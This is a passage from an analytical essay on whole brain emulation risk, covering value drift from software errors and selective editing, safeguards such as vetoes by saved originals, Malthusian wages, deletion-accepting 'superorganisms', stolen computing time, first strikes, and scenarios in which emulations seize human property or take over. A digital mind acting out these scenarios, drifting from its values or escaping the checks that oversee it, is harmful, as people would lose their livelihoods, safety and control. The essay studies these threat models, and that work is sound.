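As an invented example, suppose the program weakens the connections involved in pity by 0.1 per cent too much each subjective day. After a subjective year, they would have 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent, of their proper strength. At five times human speed, that would take 73 days. A steady, uncorrected bias like this would be more dangerous than random errors, which would partly cancel out across many connections. Living brains have ways of bringing their activity back towards its usual level, and a good model might include them too.

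Such an error might act like a drug that she could never stop taking. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain's dopamine. Some patients who had never gambled much begin to gamble compulsively, or can't stop shopping, and they often recover when the doctor lowers the dose. They keep their memories and skills throughout. Hormones can have similar effects. For example, an overactive thyroid can make a calm person anxious and irritable.

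Moral judgement can change too. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues had found that six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes approved of such sacrifices unusually often, although their general intelligence was normal. These studies suggest that someone's judgement about harming people can change while their ability to reason stays much the same. But both were small and used imaginary dilemmas, so they don't show that anyone became dangerous.

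People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but brains evolved to cope with ageing, injury and unfamiliar surroundings, not software errors. A wrong number in an emulation's program might push it into a state that no living brain could reach. If an emulation's intelligence withstood such errors better than its character did, the damage would be harder to detect than if the emulation simply broke down.

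Modellers could make the problem worse while trying to fix it. If they couldn't measure an update rule, they might train a neural network to stand in for it, and adjust the network until the emulation did the engineer's job well. The emulation might then behave like the engineer for half a minute at a time, but learn from experience in a way no human does and become less like her over the months.

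The laboratory wouldn't know which of its numbers was wrong, so it couldn't simply adjust it the way a doctor can lower the dose of a drug she prescribed. It might not even suspect an error, since anyone who had died and woken up in a computer would have other reasons to seem different.

### Life as software

A perfect copy would also change, as people do when their lives change. The emulated engineer might have little company and no body she recognised. She would know that the original was dead and that other copies of her existed.

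The best evidence about confinement comes from people who volunteered for it. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that two of them accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts the crew reported, and that one man reported symptoms of depression in most weeks. Two others showed no psychological trouble. Prisoners in solitary confinement often describe anxiety, rage and hallucinations, but a year-long study in Colorado, published in 2010, found little sign that most of the prisoners it followed in solitary got worse. The result surprised the researchers, and critics still dispute their methods.

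People react very differently to isolation, so the engineer's reaction would be hard to predict. This research mostly concerns mood, sleep and conflict, so it is a poor guide to whether isolation makes people care less about others. The men in Moscow also knew when they would get out.

An owner could ease her loneliness by running a second emulation, but that would take another 20,000 or so processors. She could talk to living people instead, but they would seem slow to her. If her owner slowed her down to match them, she would lose some of the thinking time that justified her cost.

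Losing most of the use of one's body is less distressing than healthy people tend to imagine. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes. Of those who rated their well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. The unhappiest people may not have replied. Those who did also still had a heartbeat and a living body that supplied their hormones, whereas an emulation would have only what its modellers had remembered to include.

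An emulation could be one of a hundred copies that share the same memories, which no human has ever experienced. Even identical twins, who share their genes, have different memories. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Robin Hanson predicts that emulations will base their identity less on their individual personalities and more on their team. He bases this prediction on social theory, not evidence. If he is right, the engineer might come to care more about her fellow copies than about her sister, even if the software works correctly.

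In a study of more than 19,000 people published in 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that adults of all ages reported more change in the past ten years than they expected in the next ten. A volunteer for emulation who sincerely promised to stay the same would therefore be a poor judge of whether she could. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years. An emulation running at five times human speed would live that long in a little over 24 years, and its brain need not age. Nobody knows what a person's values would be like after several such lifetimes.

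### Enhancement by selection

Writers on LessWrong have extended the idea of experimenting on altered copies. Even without understanding how a brain produces intelligence, experimenters could change a thousand copies of the engineer slightly at random, keep the one that did best on difficult problems, and repeat the process with copies of the winner. If enough changes helped, each winner would be cleverer than the last, although nobody would know why. Eventually a winner might understand her own mind well enough to take over the work of improving it.

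Sceptics reply that nearly every random change to a brain will make it worse. Defenders point out that some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain. These cases show that brains can survive large changes, but not that such changes can improve them. Selection of this kind would also require much cheaper computers, and it may not work at all.

If it did work, it would not protect her values, because the experimenters would rank the copies by their answers to difficult problems. Suppose one change helped a copy concentrate by making her worry less about other people. She would score better, and the experimenters would keep the change. Another change might improve her memory but also make her slightly more willing to lie. They would keep that change too, because the test would not reveal the side effect. Salamon and Shulman warn that once people start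 editing brains, the results can become "inhuman fast".

A toy example shows how small changes add up. All its numbers are invented. Suppose researchers could measure the engineer's concern for strangers on a scale where one unit is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ. About two-thirds of people would be within one unit of the average. Suppose also that each edit the experimenters accept moves her concern up or down by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some of these moves cancel out, so the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of edits, n:

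typical shift = 0.1 × √n

After 100 edits, the typical shift is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the shift follows a bell curve, she has about a 16 per cent chance of having lost more than one unit of concern, and about a 2 per cent chance of having lost more than two. But people have many values, and if 20 of them drifted independently in this way, the chance that at least one moved by more than two units, in either direction, would be about 61 per cent.

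The calculation assumes that changes that make her cleverer are no more likely to make her callous than kind. Suppose instead that an edit's effects on her test score and on her concern for strangers have a weak negative correlation of −0.1. The best of a thousand random edits for her test score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Choosing it therefore lowers her concern by about 3.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.032 units on average. Unlike the random shifts, these losses don't cancel out.

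| Accepted edits | Typical shift if effects are independent | Average shift with a correlation of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 up or down | 0.03 down |
| 25 | 0.5 up or down | 0.8 down |
| 100 | 1 up or down | 3.2 down |

If she began with an average concern for strangers, a loss of 3.2 units would leave her with less of it than 999 people in 1,000. If the correlation were positive, she would become far more concerned for strangers instead. Nobody knows the real correlation or how far a single edit would move a value. If each edit moved a value by only 0.001 units, a hundred edits would hardly matter.

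Changing some values would also do more harm than changing others. If the engineer came to care a little more about bridges and a little less about music, she could probably still pursue both. Losing her compassion completely would be much worse. It might even be worse than having no human values, because a mind that kept its ambition and capacity for cruelty might want people around to dominate.

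An emulation who ran this process on herself would have to accept that many of her copies would wake up impaired or mentally ill, and that she would then delete them. A cautious and compassionate person would probably refuse, so those who agreed might care less about safety than most people even before the first edit.

Selection can change a population of uploads even if nobody edits any of them. Hanson expected cheap copying to favour uploads who valued being alive even when life was hard or short, since they would be willing to make more copies of themselves.

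### Editing on purpose

An owner could also change an emulation deliberately. In a passage reproduced in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Nick Bostrom argues that it would be easy to adjust how pleasant an emulation's experience was through "the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery". It would therefore be a mistake to guess an emulation's mood from her working conditions, since she might enjoy checking drawings for a subjective century.

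Bostrom is writing there about mood, and changing someone's loyalties may be much harder. A drug might make the engineer calmer or more trusting, but it's hard to believe that any drug would make her honest with her employer and dishonest with everybody else. Still, someone who is always content has less reason to object to what she is told to do, so even a crude change in mood could remove a safeguard.

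An owner might get better results by testing emulations than by editing them. Shulman suggests that people could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, watch their software as it ran, and save a version whose loyalties they trusted. They could then replace each working copy with a fresh one before its experiences changed its values. Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* describes this as a way for emulations to share values. It might do that very well, but the shared values could be terrible. Shulman points out that billions of copies of one saved mind could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, which could defend a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

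Holden Karnofsky notes on Cold Takes that whoever sets up a virtual environment could also build in software that resets the whole community living there. Resets would prevent the community's values from drifting, but they would also prevent it from learning from mistakes about how to live.

The engineer might have good reasons to edit herself, such as to get over her grief for her old life or stop being afraid of deletion. Shulman gives a reason that even a selfish emulation would have. If she is about to split into two copies and cares equally about what happens to both, she will want them to be less selfish than she is and to care about each other, because otherwise they may waste time competing for the same computer.

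If the emulated engineer understands a change and chooses it, it isn't value drift by the definition used here. But she may not understand it. Removing her grief for her sister might also weaken whatever stopped her from hurting other people. The altered engineer would then decide on the next edit. Living people usually need months to change themselves deliberately, which gives them and their friends time for second thoughts, but an emulation might do it in an afternoon.

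### Telling drift from moral growth

Not every change in values is a loss. Most adults are glad that they no longer have the priorities they had at fifteen, but this is weak evidence that the change was good, because people tend to approve of having acquired the values they now hold. A fairer test is to explain the change to the earlier self and ask whether she endorses it.

This works well in easy cases. If a wrong number in the program turned the emulated engineer into a compulsive gambler, the woman who was scanned would be horrified, even after someone explained the error to her. If the emulation learned to be more patient with junior colleagues, she would probably be pleased.

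John Newton is a harder case. Newton, an Englishman, took command of a slave ship in 1750 and later wrote that he had felt no scruples about the trade at the time. He left the sea in 1754, became a clergyman, and in 1788 published a pamphlet condemning the slave trade. The captain of 1750 already knew what happened on slave ships, and he might well have rejected the pamphlet if he had read it then. If so, his change of heart would count as drift under the test, though almost everyone now would call it moral growth.

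An explanation that included the thirty-eight years of experience that changed his mind would surely persuade the younger Newton, because it would turn him into the older one. Real growth can fail the test if the explanation is too short, but nearly every change would pass if the explanation could be long enough to remake the listener. A sufficiently clever and patient successor might be able to talk the engineer into endorsing tyranny.

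Emulation would at least let people study this problem by experiment. *Long reflection reading list* includes a thought experiment in which someone explores their own values with the help of a wise adviser and modelled copies of their younger self. They could learn what they would have valued if they had met the same ideas in a different city or read the same philosophers in a different order. Researchers could likewise explain a proposed change to twenty fresh copies of the engineer in twenty different ways. Her approval would carry weight if all the copies accepted the change, but would mostly reflect the speakers' skill if the copies split according to who had spoken first.

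Even a unanimous answer would only show that the change was faithful to the engineer. Twenty copies of Captain Newton might have voted to keep the slave trade, without a vote from the enslaved people in his ship's hold. The test is therefore much better for detecting faulty software than for settling moral questions, which need the judgement of the people affected.

### Safeguards

The simplest way to apply the test is to keep the saved original as a judge. Before each edit takes effect, the laboratory wakes an unaltered copy of the engineer, lets her question the new version and study its behavior, and gives her a veto. The laboratory should start a fresh copy for each review, because a judge who stayed awake for years would change too. Each judge would then have to learn the case from the beginning. Her thinking would cost $8,000 an hour on 2027 hardware, so forty hours of study would cost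 $320,000.

A more serious weakness than cost is that the saved original runs on the same program as the version she is judging, with the same mistaken update rules. If these rules make the running version callous over a subjective year, the original will still be herself during a forty-hour review and may spot the difference. But if the model was wrong from the first moment, the original has the same fault, and only living people who knew the engineer could notice it. The original may also be slower and less clever than the version she is judging, which could guess what she wanted to hear.

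Small steps would help if each were small enough to inspect and reverse. Experimenters could leave long intervals between rounds of selection, so that each improved version had time to look for damage to her values and suggest a safer method. They could also stop at someone only slightly cleverer than the engineer. But small steps are dangerous if each version is judged only by the one before. In the toy example, every judge might accept a shift of 0.1, and after a hundred edits the total could be 1 or even 3. The first original therefore has to judge every version, with a limit on the total change. Comparing each version with the original also makes changes easier to detect, since a questionnaire too imprecise to detect a shift of 0.1 might still detect a shift of 1.

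Emulations of several different people could check one another. If the engineer became reckless, an emulated nurse and an emulated judge might notice before she did. This protects against a change in one person's values, but much less against a fault in the software they all share. A small group that lived together for centuries might also drift in the same direction without noticing. Living people outside the group would notice more, if they could still follow what the emulations were doing.

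The safeguards also raise a moral problem. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that developers need to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Repeatedly testing, restoring and deleting an emulated person could avoid the first danger but cause the second. The altered engineer might be conscious and like who she had become, and she might beg the laboratory not to restore the old version.

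A veto over edits to an emulation works only if whoever controls the computers obeys it. If an owner has paid to make an emulated engineer smarter, and competitors are editing theirs too, the owner will be tempted to overrule a judge who objects that the edited version has become a little cold.

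## How emulations with decent values could still cause a catastrophe together

An owner who overrules the judge may mean no harm. If he stops editing while his competitors continue, they will win the contracts and the editing will go on without him. Similarly, many emulations and employers could each make a defensible choice and end up in a world that almost none of them would have chosen.

### Wages when employers can copy workers

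In *The Age of Em*, Hanson works out what happens to wages if emulations are cheap, markets are competitive and governments regulate little. Firms will copy an emulated engineer if running the copy costs less than hiring a living one. Each copy adds to the supply of engineers, which lowers their wages. Copying stays profitable until a copy earns just enough to cover its hardware, electricity and cooling.

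Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Bryan Caplan writes in Econlib that the model has been wrong about biological humans for centuries but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. Wages would still fall if 999 of those people held out for a comfortable wage and one didn't, because employers could fill every job she can do with copies of her.

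The table compares a living engineer who charges $200 an hour with an emulation that does the same work at the same speed. The first row uses the estimated running cost on 2027 hardware.

| Cost of running the emulation for an hour | Who gets ordinary engineering work | Hourly wage under full competition | Living engineer's income from 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Living engineers | $200 | $400,000 |
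| $100 | Emulations, unless living engineers halve their price | $100 | $200,000 |
| $1 | Emulations | $1 | $2,000 |

If the hardware to run an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, emulations have no effect on ordinary wages. At $100 an hour, a human engineer takes a large pay cut but can still live well, and a bookkeeper who earns $40 an hour still costs less than any emulation. At $1 an hour, both lose their livelihoods. Even if their work paid $4 an hour, four times the hardware cost, they would earn only $8,000 for a full year. People who pour concrete would keep their livelihoods longer, until robots could do the work cheaply. So would people in what Korinek (2022) calls nostalgic jobs, which customers prefer to have a human do.

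Even after the technology's cost fell to $1 an hour, wages would stay higher until factories had built enough computers. Shulman points out that while hardware is scarce, people who want to run more copies will bid up its rent. If engineering still pays $200 an hour and a processor cluster costs $1 an hour to build and power, the cluster's owner can charge almost $200 an hour and keep the difference.

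Hanson therefore expects humans to live comfortably on their investments. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan calls this view "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought population growth made people richer. Whether a particular person could live this way depends on how much she owns and how fast the economy grows. The engineer's sister has $200,000 in shares. Hanson's working assumption is that an emulation economy would double every month. If her shares kept pace, they would be worth about $819 million after a year. Caplan finds this growth rate far-fetched, because zoning rules, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth, and he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present rate. If growth rose from 3 to 6 per cent, the sister would have $212,000 after a year, and in most rich countries she could not live on the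 extra $12,000. Her neighbour, who has a good salary but no savings, would have nothing to live on at either growth rate.

Humans could thus be rich as a group while most were destitute. Korinek argues that if wages fall far enough, avoiding "mass misery" will require widely owned capital or public benefits. A much larger economy could pay for such benefits. World output is now roughly $115 trillion a year. If it were ten times larger, giving $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would take about 7 per cent of it. But somebody would have to tax the emulations, or the people who owned them, to raise the money.

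*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the wage argument to AGI of any kind, not just emulations. Technical progress might hold wages up for a time by making labour more productive. But in the long run, land and energy are likely to limit production, because investment can't create more of them. Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. If software AGI comes first, as now seems likely, and does the engineer's work on a few processors, her emulation won't be able to compete with it.

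### Whether humans could keep what they own

Hanson's comparison of humans with pensioners relies on personal ties as well as shared laws and markets, since workers today have retired parents and friends. He grants that emulations won't expect to become human, whereas workers expect to become old. But emulations would retire too, and those retirees would be vulnerable in similar ways.

On Econlib, Caplan applies his argument about fast generations to property too. He estimates that a 0.5 per cent chance of emulations seizing human property in each of their generations would add up to about 40 per cent in one human year. A war takes calendar time to prepare, but a parliament of fast emulations could pass a confiscatory tax over a weekend. But the calculation assumes that the odds are the same in every generation, whatever happened in earlier ones. If a constitution had protected humans for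 fifty generations, that would be some evidence that the risk was lower than Caplan supposes.

Personal ties to humans would also weaken quickly. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible with age, so emulations would have to retire within a few subjective centuries, which is a few months of calendar time at a thousand times human speed. Working emulations who remembered human relatives would soon be gone, unless employers kept going back to early saved copies.

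Seizing one group's property also need not destroy property rights for everyone else. In 1972 Idi Amin's government expelled most of Uganda's Asians and gave away their businesses. The economy suffered badly. Uganda would have been better off leaving them alone, but that did not protect them.

Voting would not reliably protect humans either, since a candidate could win an election by making copies of her supporters. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and suggests weighting votes by speed, which would give slow humans very little influence. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue more broadly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that current human norms will not always suit a society shared with digital minds. Lawmakers would therefore have to change the rules before emulations were numerous, and in a way that later majorities couldn't easily undo.

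### Traits that survive because they pay

Low wages would also affect which emulations remained. Evolution produced creatures who value things like music, jokes, friendship and idle curiosity for their own sake, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom sees no guarantee that further competition will preserve such creatures.

He describes two ways they could disappear. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better, until the remaining system works very efficiently and may not be conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious, but those that only work and reproduce outcompete the rest. Salamon and Shulman say the essay describes a world in which people can engineer job skills separately from the parts of a mind that usually come with them.

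The second process needs only a small difference in growth. Imagine two equally large groups of emulations. The first group reinvests everything it earns and doubles every month. The second spends a little on music and multiplies by 1.9. After t months the musicians' share of the population is

share = 0.95ᵗ / (1 + 0.95ᵗ)

The musicians' share falls to 35 per cent after a year, 7 per cent after 50 months and 0.6 per cent after 100 months. No one has attacked them, and their number keeps growing as long as there is room. But when electricity and land run short, the first group can outbid the musicians, who must then give up music or stop running.

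In the comments on Caplan's criticisms in Econlib, a reader asked what such an economy would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and communication. Such an economy could be enormous and still have very little value if its workers found nothing worthwhile in their lives.

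Hanson doesn't expect their lives to be so bleak. He thinks people will understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of adjustments, so employers who want the engineer's skill will have to take the rest of her mind too. He also expects competition to favour emulations who are agreeable, married and religious, because such people work better. The emulations would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings.

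The disagreement depends on how easily someone can separate a skill from the person who has it. Hanson is probably right about the first emulations, but he is less likely to be right about later ones. He expects the era to last only a year or two of calendar time, but at the speed he considers typical, emulations would experience that as one or two thousand years. Emulated neuroscientists who could experiment on copies of themselves might learn a great deal in that time.

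Owning capital would give some protection. An emulation with a large fortune could play the piano all day without competing for a job. But if she spent all her income while others reinvested theirs, her share of the world's wealth would shrink, and so would her influence over the laws that protected her fortune.

### Groups that accept deletion

A willingness to be deleted is one trait that would give emulations a competitive advantage. Suppose the hardware to run an emulation costs $1 an hour. An emulation who wants to go on living runs all day but works only half of it, so she has to earn $2 for each hour of work. One of Shulman's superorganisms, whose members accept deletion after each task, has to earn little more than $1. If the wage settles at $1.20, the superorganism makes a profit and the other emulation can't pay for her hardware. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come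 to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

Members of these groups need not be selfish or cruel. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so willingly a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. A group with that kind of loyalty might control a growing share of the economy. Salamon and Shulman also mention that copies of a single upload could take over by economic means or by hacking. If the same group ran the police, there could be one officer for every other resident.

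A government could ban copying emulations for short tasks and deleting them afterwards. Shulman doubts that such a ban would last if other countries allowed the practice. If its economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed it might soon have most of the world's wealth and weapons. Countries that disliked the practice would then have a reason to allow it too. This argument depends heavily on Hanson's growth rates. If growth were closer to what Caplan expects, governments would have years to negotiate.

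Copies might also stop agreeing with one another. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, and he isn't sure whether copies would lose the sense of being the same person gradually or suddenly as they grew apart. This divergence would limit a superorganism whose members ran for years, but it would have little effect on one that replaced its members every hour. The leaders would probably be the weak point, because the copies who planned a long campaign would need to remember how it was going, and so would run long enough to start disagreeing.

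Shulman thinks the same loyalty could prevent some disasters. Two governments that don't trust each other could each contribute copies they trust to joint inspection teams. The teams would search both countries for forbidden weapons or experiments, send only short public messages, and return regularly to their saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Enough such agreements could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to make and enforce decisions for the whole world.

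A singleton could stop the competition that squeezes out music and friendship, but it could also impose terrible values permanently, with nobody left outside to resist. Shulman accepts that superorganisms make uncontrolled competition less likely but increase the danger of permanent bad values. He proposes choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, since their characters might shape whatever authority followed.

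### Stolen computers and first strikes

All the reassurances about property assume that owners can keep control of their computers. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) connects the danger to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can generally enforce their rights to computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take that time.

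With emulations, computing time would be labour. Somebody who broke into a data centre that could run ten thousand engineers, and who had a copy of one engineer willing to help, would have a workforce, whereas a break-in today yields information or some free processing. Theft would also undermine the hope that humans could live on their capital, because much of that capital would be computers.

A thief might also steal an emulation. Hanson thinks most emulations would fear this because it could lead to slavery, torture, exposed secrets and lost investments. The engineer couldn't cancel her memories the way a bank cancels a stolen password. An interrogator could ask a thousand fresh copies of her the same question, each in a different way, and none of them would know what the others had revealed. Hanson says emulations would have many ways to guard against theft, and he expects theft to provoke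 great moral outrage.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation with open methods and free software. They think openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, and possibly more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable. They see some arguments that good security is achievable. Fast emulations could help by checking programs far more thoroughly than human programmers do, but attackers could also use them to look for flaws, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

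Insecurity and rapid growth could also tempt governments that prefer peace to attack first. Let q be the chance that a rival will soon be able to disarm a country, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of starting a war now. To a government that compares only these, attacking looks better when

q × L > C

If L is 100 and C is 40, it attacks once it thinks q is above 40 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's preparations raise the other's estimate of q. If a lead can grow from slight to overwhelming in a few months, neither side has much time to find out whether its fears are justified.

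Superorganisms would lower C. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. This is a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but for a superorganism that can build new hardware, losing nine in ten copies is no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. It would take 3.3 doublings to regain its former size, or a little over three months at Hanson's rate.

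That recovery depends on the factories and power stations surviving, and a sensible enemy would aim at them. Hanson adds that emulations would fear war's destruction even if they didn't fear death, and that older minds, which he expects most emulations to have, tend to prefer peace. But he also expects the emulations' poverty to make war more likely. The humans in the country would be much worse off than the emulations, because nobody could restore a human from a saved copy.

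### Would a world run by emulations be a catastrophe?

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, reviews the future Hanson describes in Scientific American and asks whether people should let it happen. He thinks Hanson is too optimistic that humans could live on their investments. He argues that uploads so much cleverer than humans should be able to find a way to take all the income, and that humans would then die out unless the uploads gave them some sort of welfare.

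He takes seriously the case for letting uploads take over. They might be more rational than humans and deal better with global warming and nuclear weapons. If they were conscious, they could fill the world with the same experiences that make human lives worth living. Hanson goes further and calls emulations our descendants, which would make their taking over from humans much like children taking over from their parents. He writes that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em", and says they would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors.

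Baum's first objection to replacing humanity with uploads is that they might not be conscious. If they felt nothing, the replacement would end everything that makes life worth living, however well they ran the planet. They might also be conscious but have worse experiences than ours. And if they lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson suggests, a few large bombs could kill them all. Caplan objects that almost everyone means biological humans when they talk about their descendants. He complains that Hanson assumes in his book, without saying so, that emulations are as human as anyone else.

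How humans lost their place would also matter. If emulations let billions of people starve, or killed them in a war, that would be a catastrophe even if the emulations were happy for a million years afterwards. Thinking of emulations as humanity's children wouldn't change this, since parents don't normally expect their children to take the house while they are still living in it.

The harder case is one in which humans live long, comfortable lives but can never again change how the world is run. This is a catastrophe by the definition used here if "humanity" means biological humans. Someone who counts the emulated engineer as a human being could reply that humanity is still in control. That reply is reasonable while emulations remain recognisably like the people they came from, but much weaker if competition leaves them caring only about work.

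## Whether building emulations first would reduce the danger

Someone can accept that emulations might ruin wages, start wars or stop behaving decently, and still want people to build them as soon as possible, because software AGI could be more dangerous and a world that already had emulations might handle it better. On this view, the value of emulations as a safety measure depends on whether they arrive early enough to help.

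### The case for emulations first

Salamon and Shulman claim that the present situation can't last and will eventually give way to tyranny, extinction, or an explosion of machine intelligence that people either control or don't. A world with emulations wouldn't last either, so they ask only whether passing through it improves the odds of a good outcome. Salamon thinks it probably does.

One reason building emulations first might reduce the danger is that people could prepare for them. Lawmakers know a fair amount about people, so they could write detailed rules for emulations in advance, which nobody can do for a machine whose design is still unknown. A parliament could decide today how many copies of one engineer a firm may run and who may hold the saved versions, and the rules would still make sense once she was emulated. Such preparation would help most in an arms race, where a developer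 who is behind is tempted to skip safety work.

Emulated researchers would also have more time to think, and their tools wouldn't outpace them. Salamon quotes Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Since emulations speed up along with their computers, the required IQ would stop falling for them, and they could keep track of an AI program they were testing more easily than living researchers could.

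A 2023 LessWrong dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, discusses a plan by David Dalrymple (davidad) to produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Other plans try to slow AI down or make safety researchers more productive, whereas this one would "simply" run the researchers faster. OpenAI was then proposing to build an automated safety researcher, and the dialogue's organiser thought an uploaded human might come with a better guarantee of good aims than a language model.

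One reason for that hope, according to Anders Sandberg, a participant, is that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise the signs that something is seriously wrong with one. He admits that a copy might be only "humanish", behaving like a person while working differently inside, but he expects experimenters could check whether its responses have the same causes as a living brain's. Dalrymple and another participant, Lisa Thiergart, were wary of the shortcut of training a model to predict brain activity as language models predict words. Such a model might behave quite differently in situations unlike its training data.

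Running safety researchers faster helps only if AI developers don't speed up by the same amount. Suppose that at today's pace, making software AGI safe would take 20 years and building it would take 10. If only the safety researchers run five times faster, they finish in 4 years, 6 years before AGI arrives. If both groups run five times faster, AGI arrives after 2 years, before the 4 years of safety work are done. Whether building emulations first reduces the danger therefore depends on who owns the first emulations and what the owner asks them to do.

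### Partial emulations might speed up software AGI

Salamon says emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three would also speed up AI modelled on the brain. She is least sure about this part of the plan. The 2023 dialogue lists the same worry among the questions the participants did not get to.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* turns the worry into a full argument. The essay accepts that a true emulation would probably be worth its risks, and objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way:

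1. Scientists will learn to copy the brain piece by piece, because some parts are much harder to measure than others.
2. Some of the pieces that produce intelligence will work long before anyone can copy a whole person.
3. AI developers will take those pieces and build more capable systems with them.
4. More capable AI, arriving sooner, makes human extinction more likely.

A project might work out how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns new skills while still knowing little about hormones or the circuits behind guilt and affection. It couldn't copy the engineer, but an AI company could run the learning method on far more simulated cortex than a human brain contains, and train it on whatever work is profitable. The essay's rule of thumb is that solving nearly all of the problem would be wonderful, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be bad.

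Filling gaps in the measurements with machine learning would make this worse, according to the essay, because finding a method that works is much easier than finding the one a human brain uses. Each gap filled this way would make the copy more capable without making it more human, and would show AI companies how to do the same. Secrecy isn't promising either, since the project would need many people for many years.

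The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reaches a far less alarming estimate. It multiplies two fractions:

speed-up per year = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (the project's share of relevant neuroscience)

The memo puts the first fraction at about 3 per cent. Neuroscience inspired the original neural networks, but it has contributed very little to AI in the past five years. The second fraction is about 7 per cent for a project costing $100 million, because the world spends $1–2 billion a year on the kinds of brain research that bear on computation. The product is 0.21 per cent, so the project would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days for each year that it is away. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days per year.

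This answers the fear that a modest grant would be reckless, but it is less informative about a project big enough to succeed, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, then for each year that AGI is away, $10 billion would bring it forward by about eleven weeks on the central estimate and about a year on the high one. That is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how much the answer depends on scale. The past is also a poor guide. AI may have borrowed little from brains because neuroscientists understood too little about them, and emulation research aims to change that.

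The essay acknowledges that mapping the brain's connections, without working out how it learns, might do more good than harm, as Steven Byrnes has argued. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method, which many laboratories already study in small samples, so a map of a whole brain would add little. It would help more with the older, messier regions that give people their innate drives, including whatever makes them care about one another, and safety researchers would like to understand those drives. This division seems reasonable, but a team that wanted a working copy of the engineer would also have to work out how the brain learns, because the copy would have to be able to learn.

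### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers several reasons for wanting emulations first: people might understand them better than other AI, they would inherit human motives, and the change might come more slowly. He shares the worry about spillover, and thinks that AI that copies half-understood parts of the brain could be worse than either a true emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

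He also points out that if emulations came first, somebody would still build software AGI later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. If people instead go straight to software AGI and it turns out well, it could help them manage emulations safely afterwards.

The comparison is easy to write down. Let A be the risk of catastrophe from going straight to software AGI, and E the risk from the arrival of emulations. Let B be the risk from software AGI in a world that has already survived emulations. Then

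risk with emulations first = E + (1 − E) × B

Emulations first is the safer order only if this is smaller than A. The percentages below are invented.

| A: straight to software AGI | E: emulations | B: software AGI afterwards | Total with emulations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |

In the last row, emulations make software AGI ten times safer, but building them first still isn't worth it, because their arrival is as dangerous as software AGI would have been without them. The plan makes sense for people who are very worried about software AGI and not very worried about emulations.

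Supporters can reply that B might be much lower than A. By then the world would have had practice with digital minds. Governments worried about stolen copies and emulated criminals might already police large computers, making it harder to train a dangerous AI in secret. Emulated researchers running at high speed would have had longer to study the problem, and a machine that thought a hundred times faster than a human would have less of an advantage over emulations running fifty times faster.

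But B could also be higher. If several rival countries had emulations, each could use them to race towards software AGI, and competition might already have eroded the values that were supposed to make emulations trustworthy. The interval between the two transitions might also be short. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* proposes that emulation won't last as a recognisable stage, because something more productive will become available almost as soon as emulations exist. If that took six months, emulated researchers running at five times human speed would have two and a half subjective years to prepare, including time spent waiting for experiments.

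### Too late and too expensive

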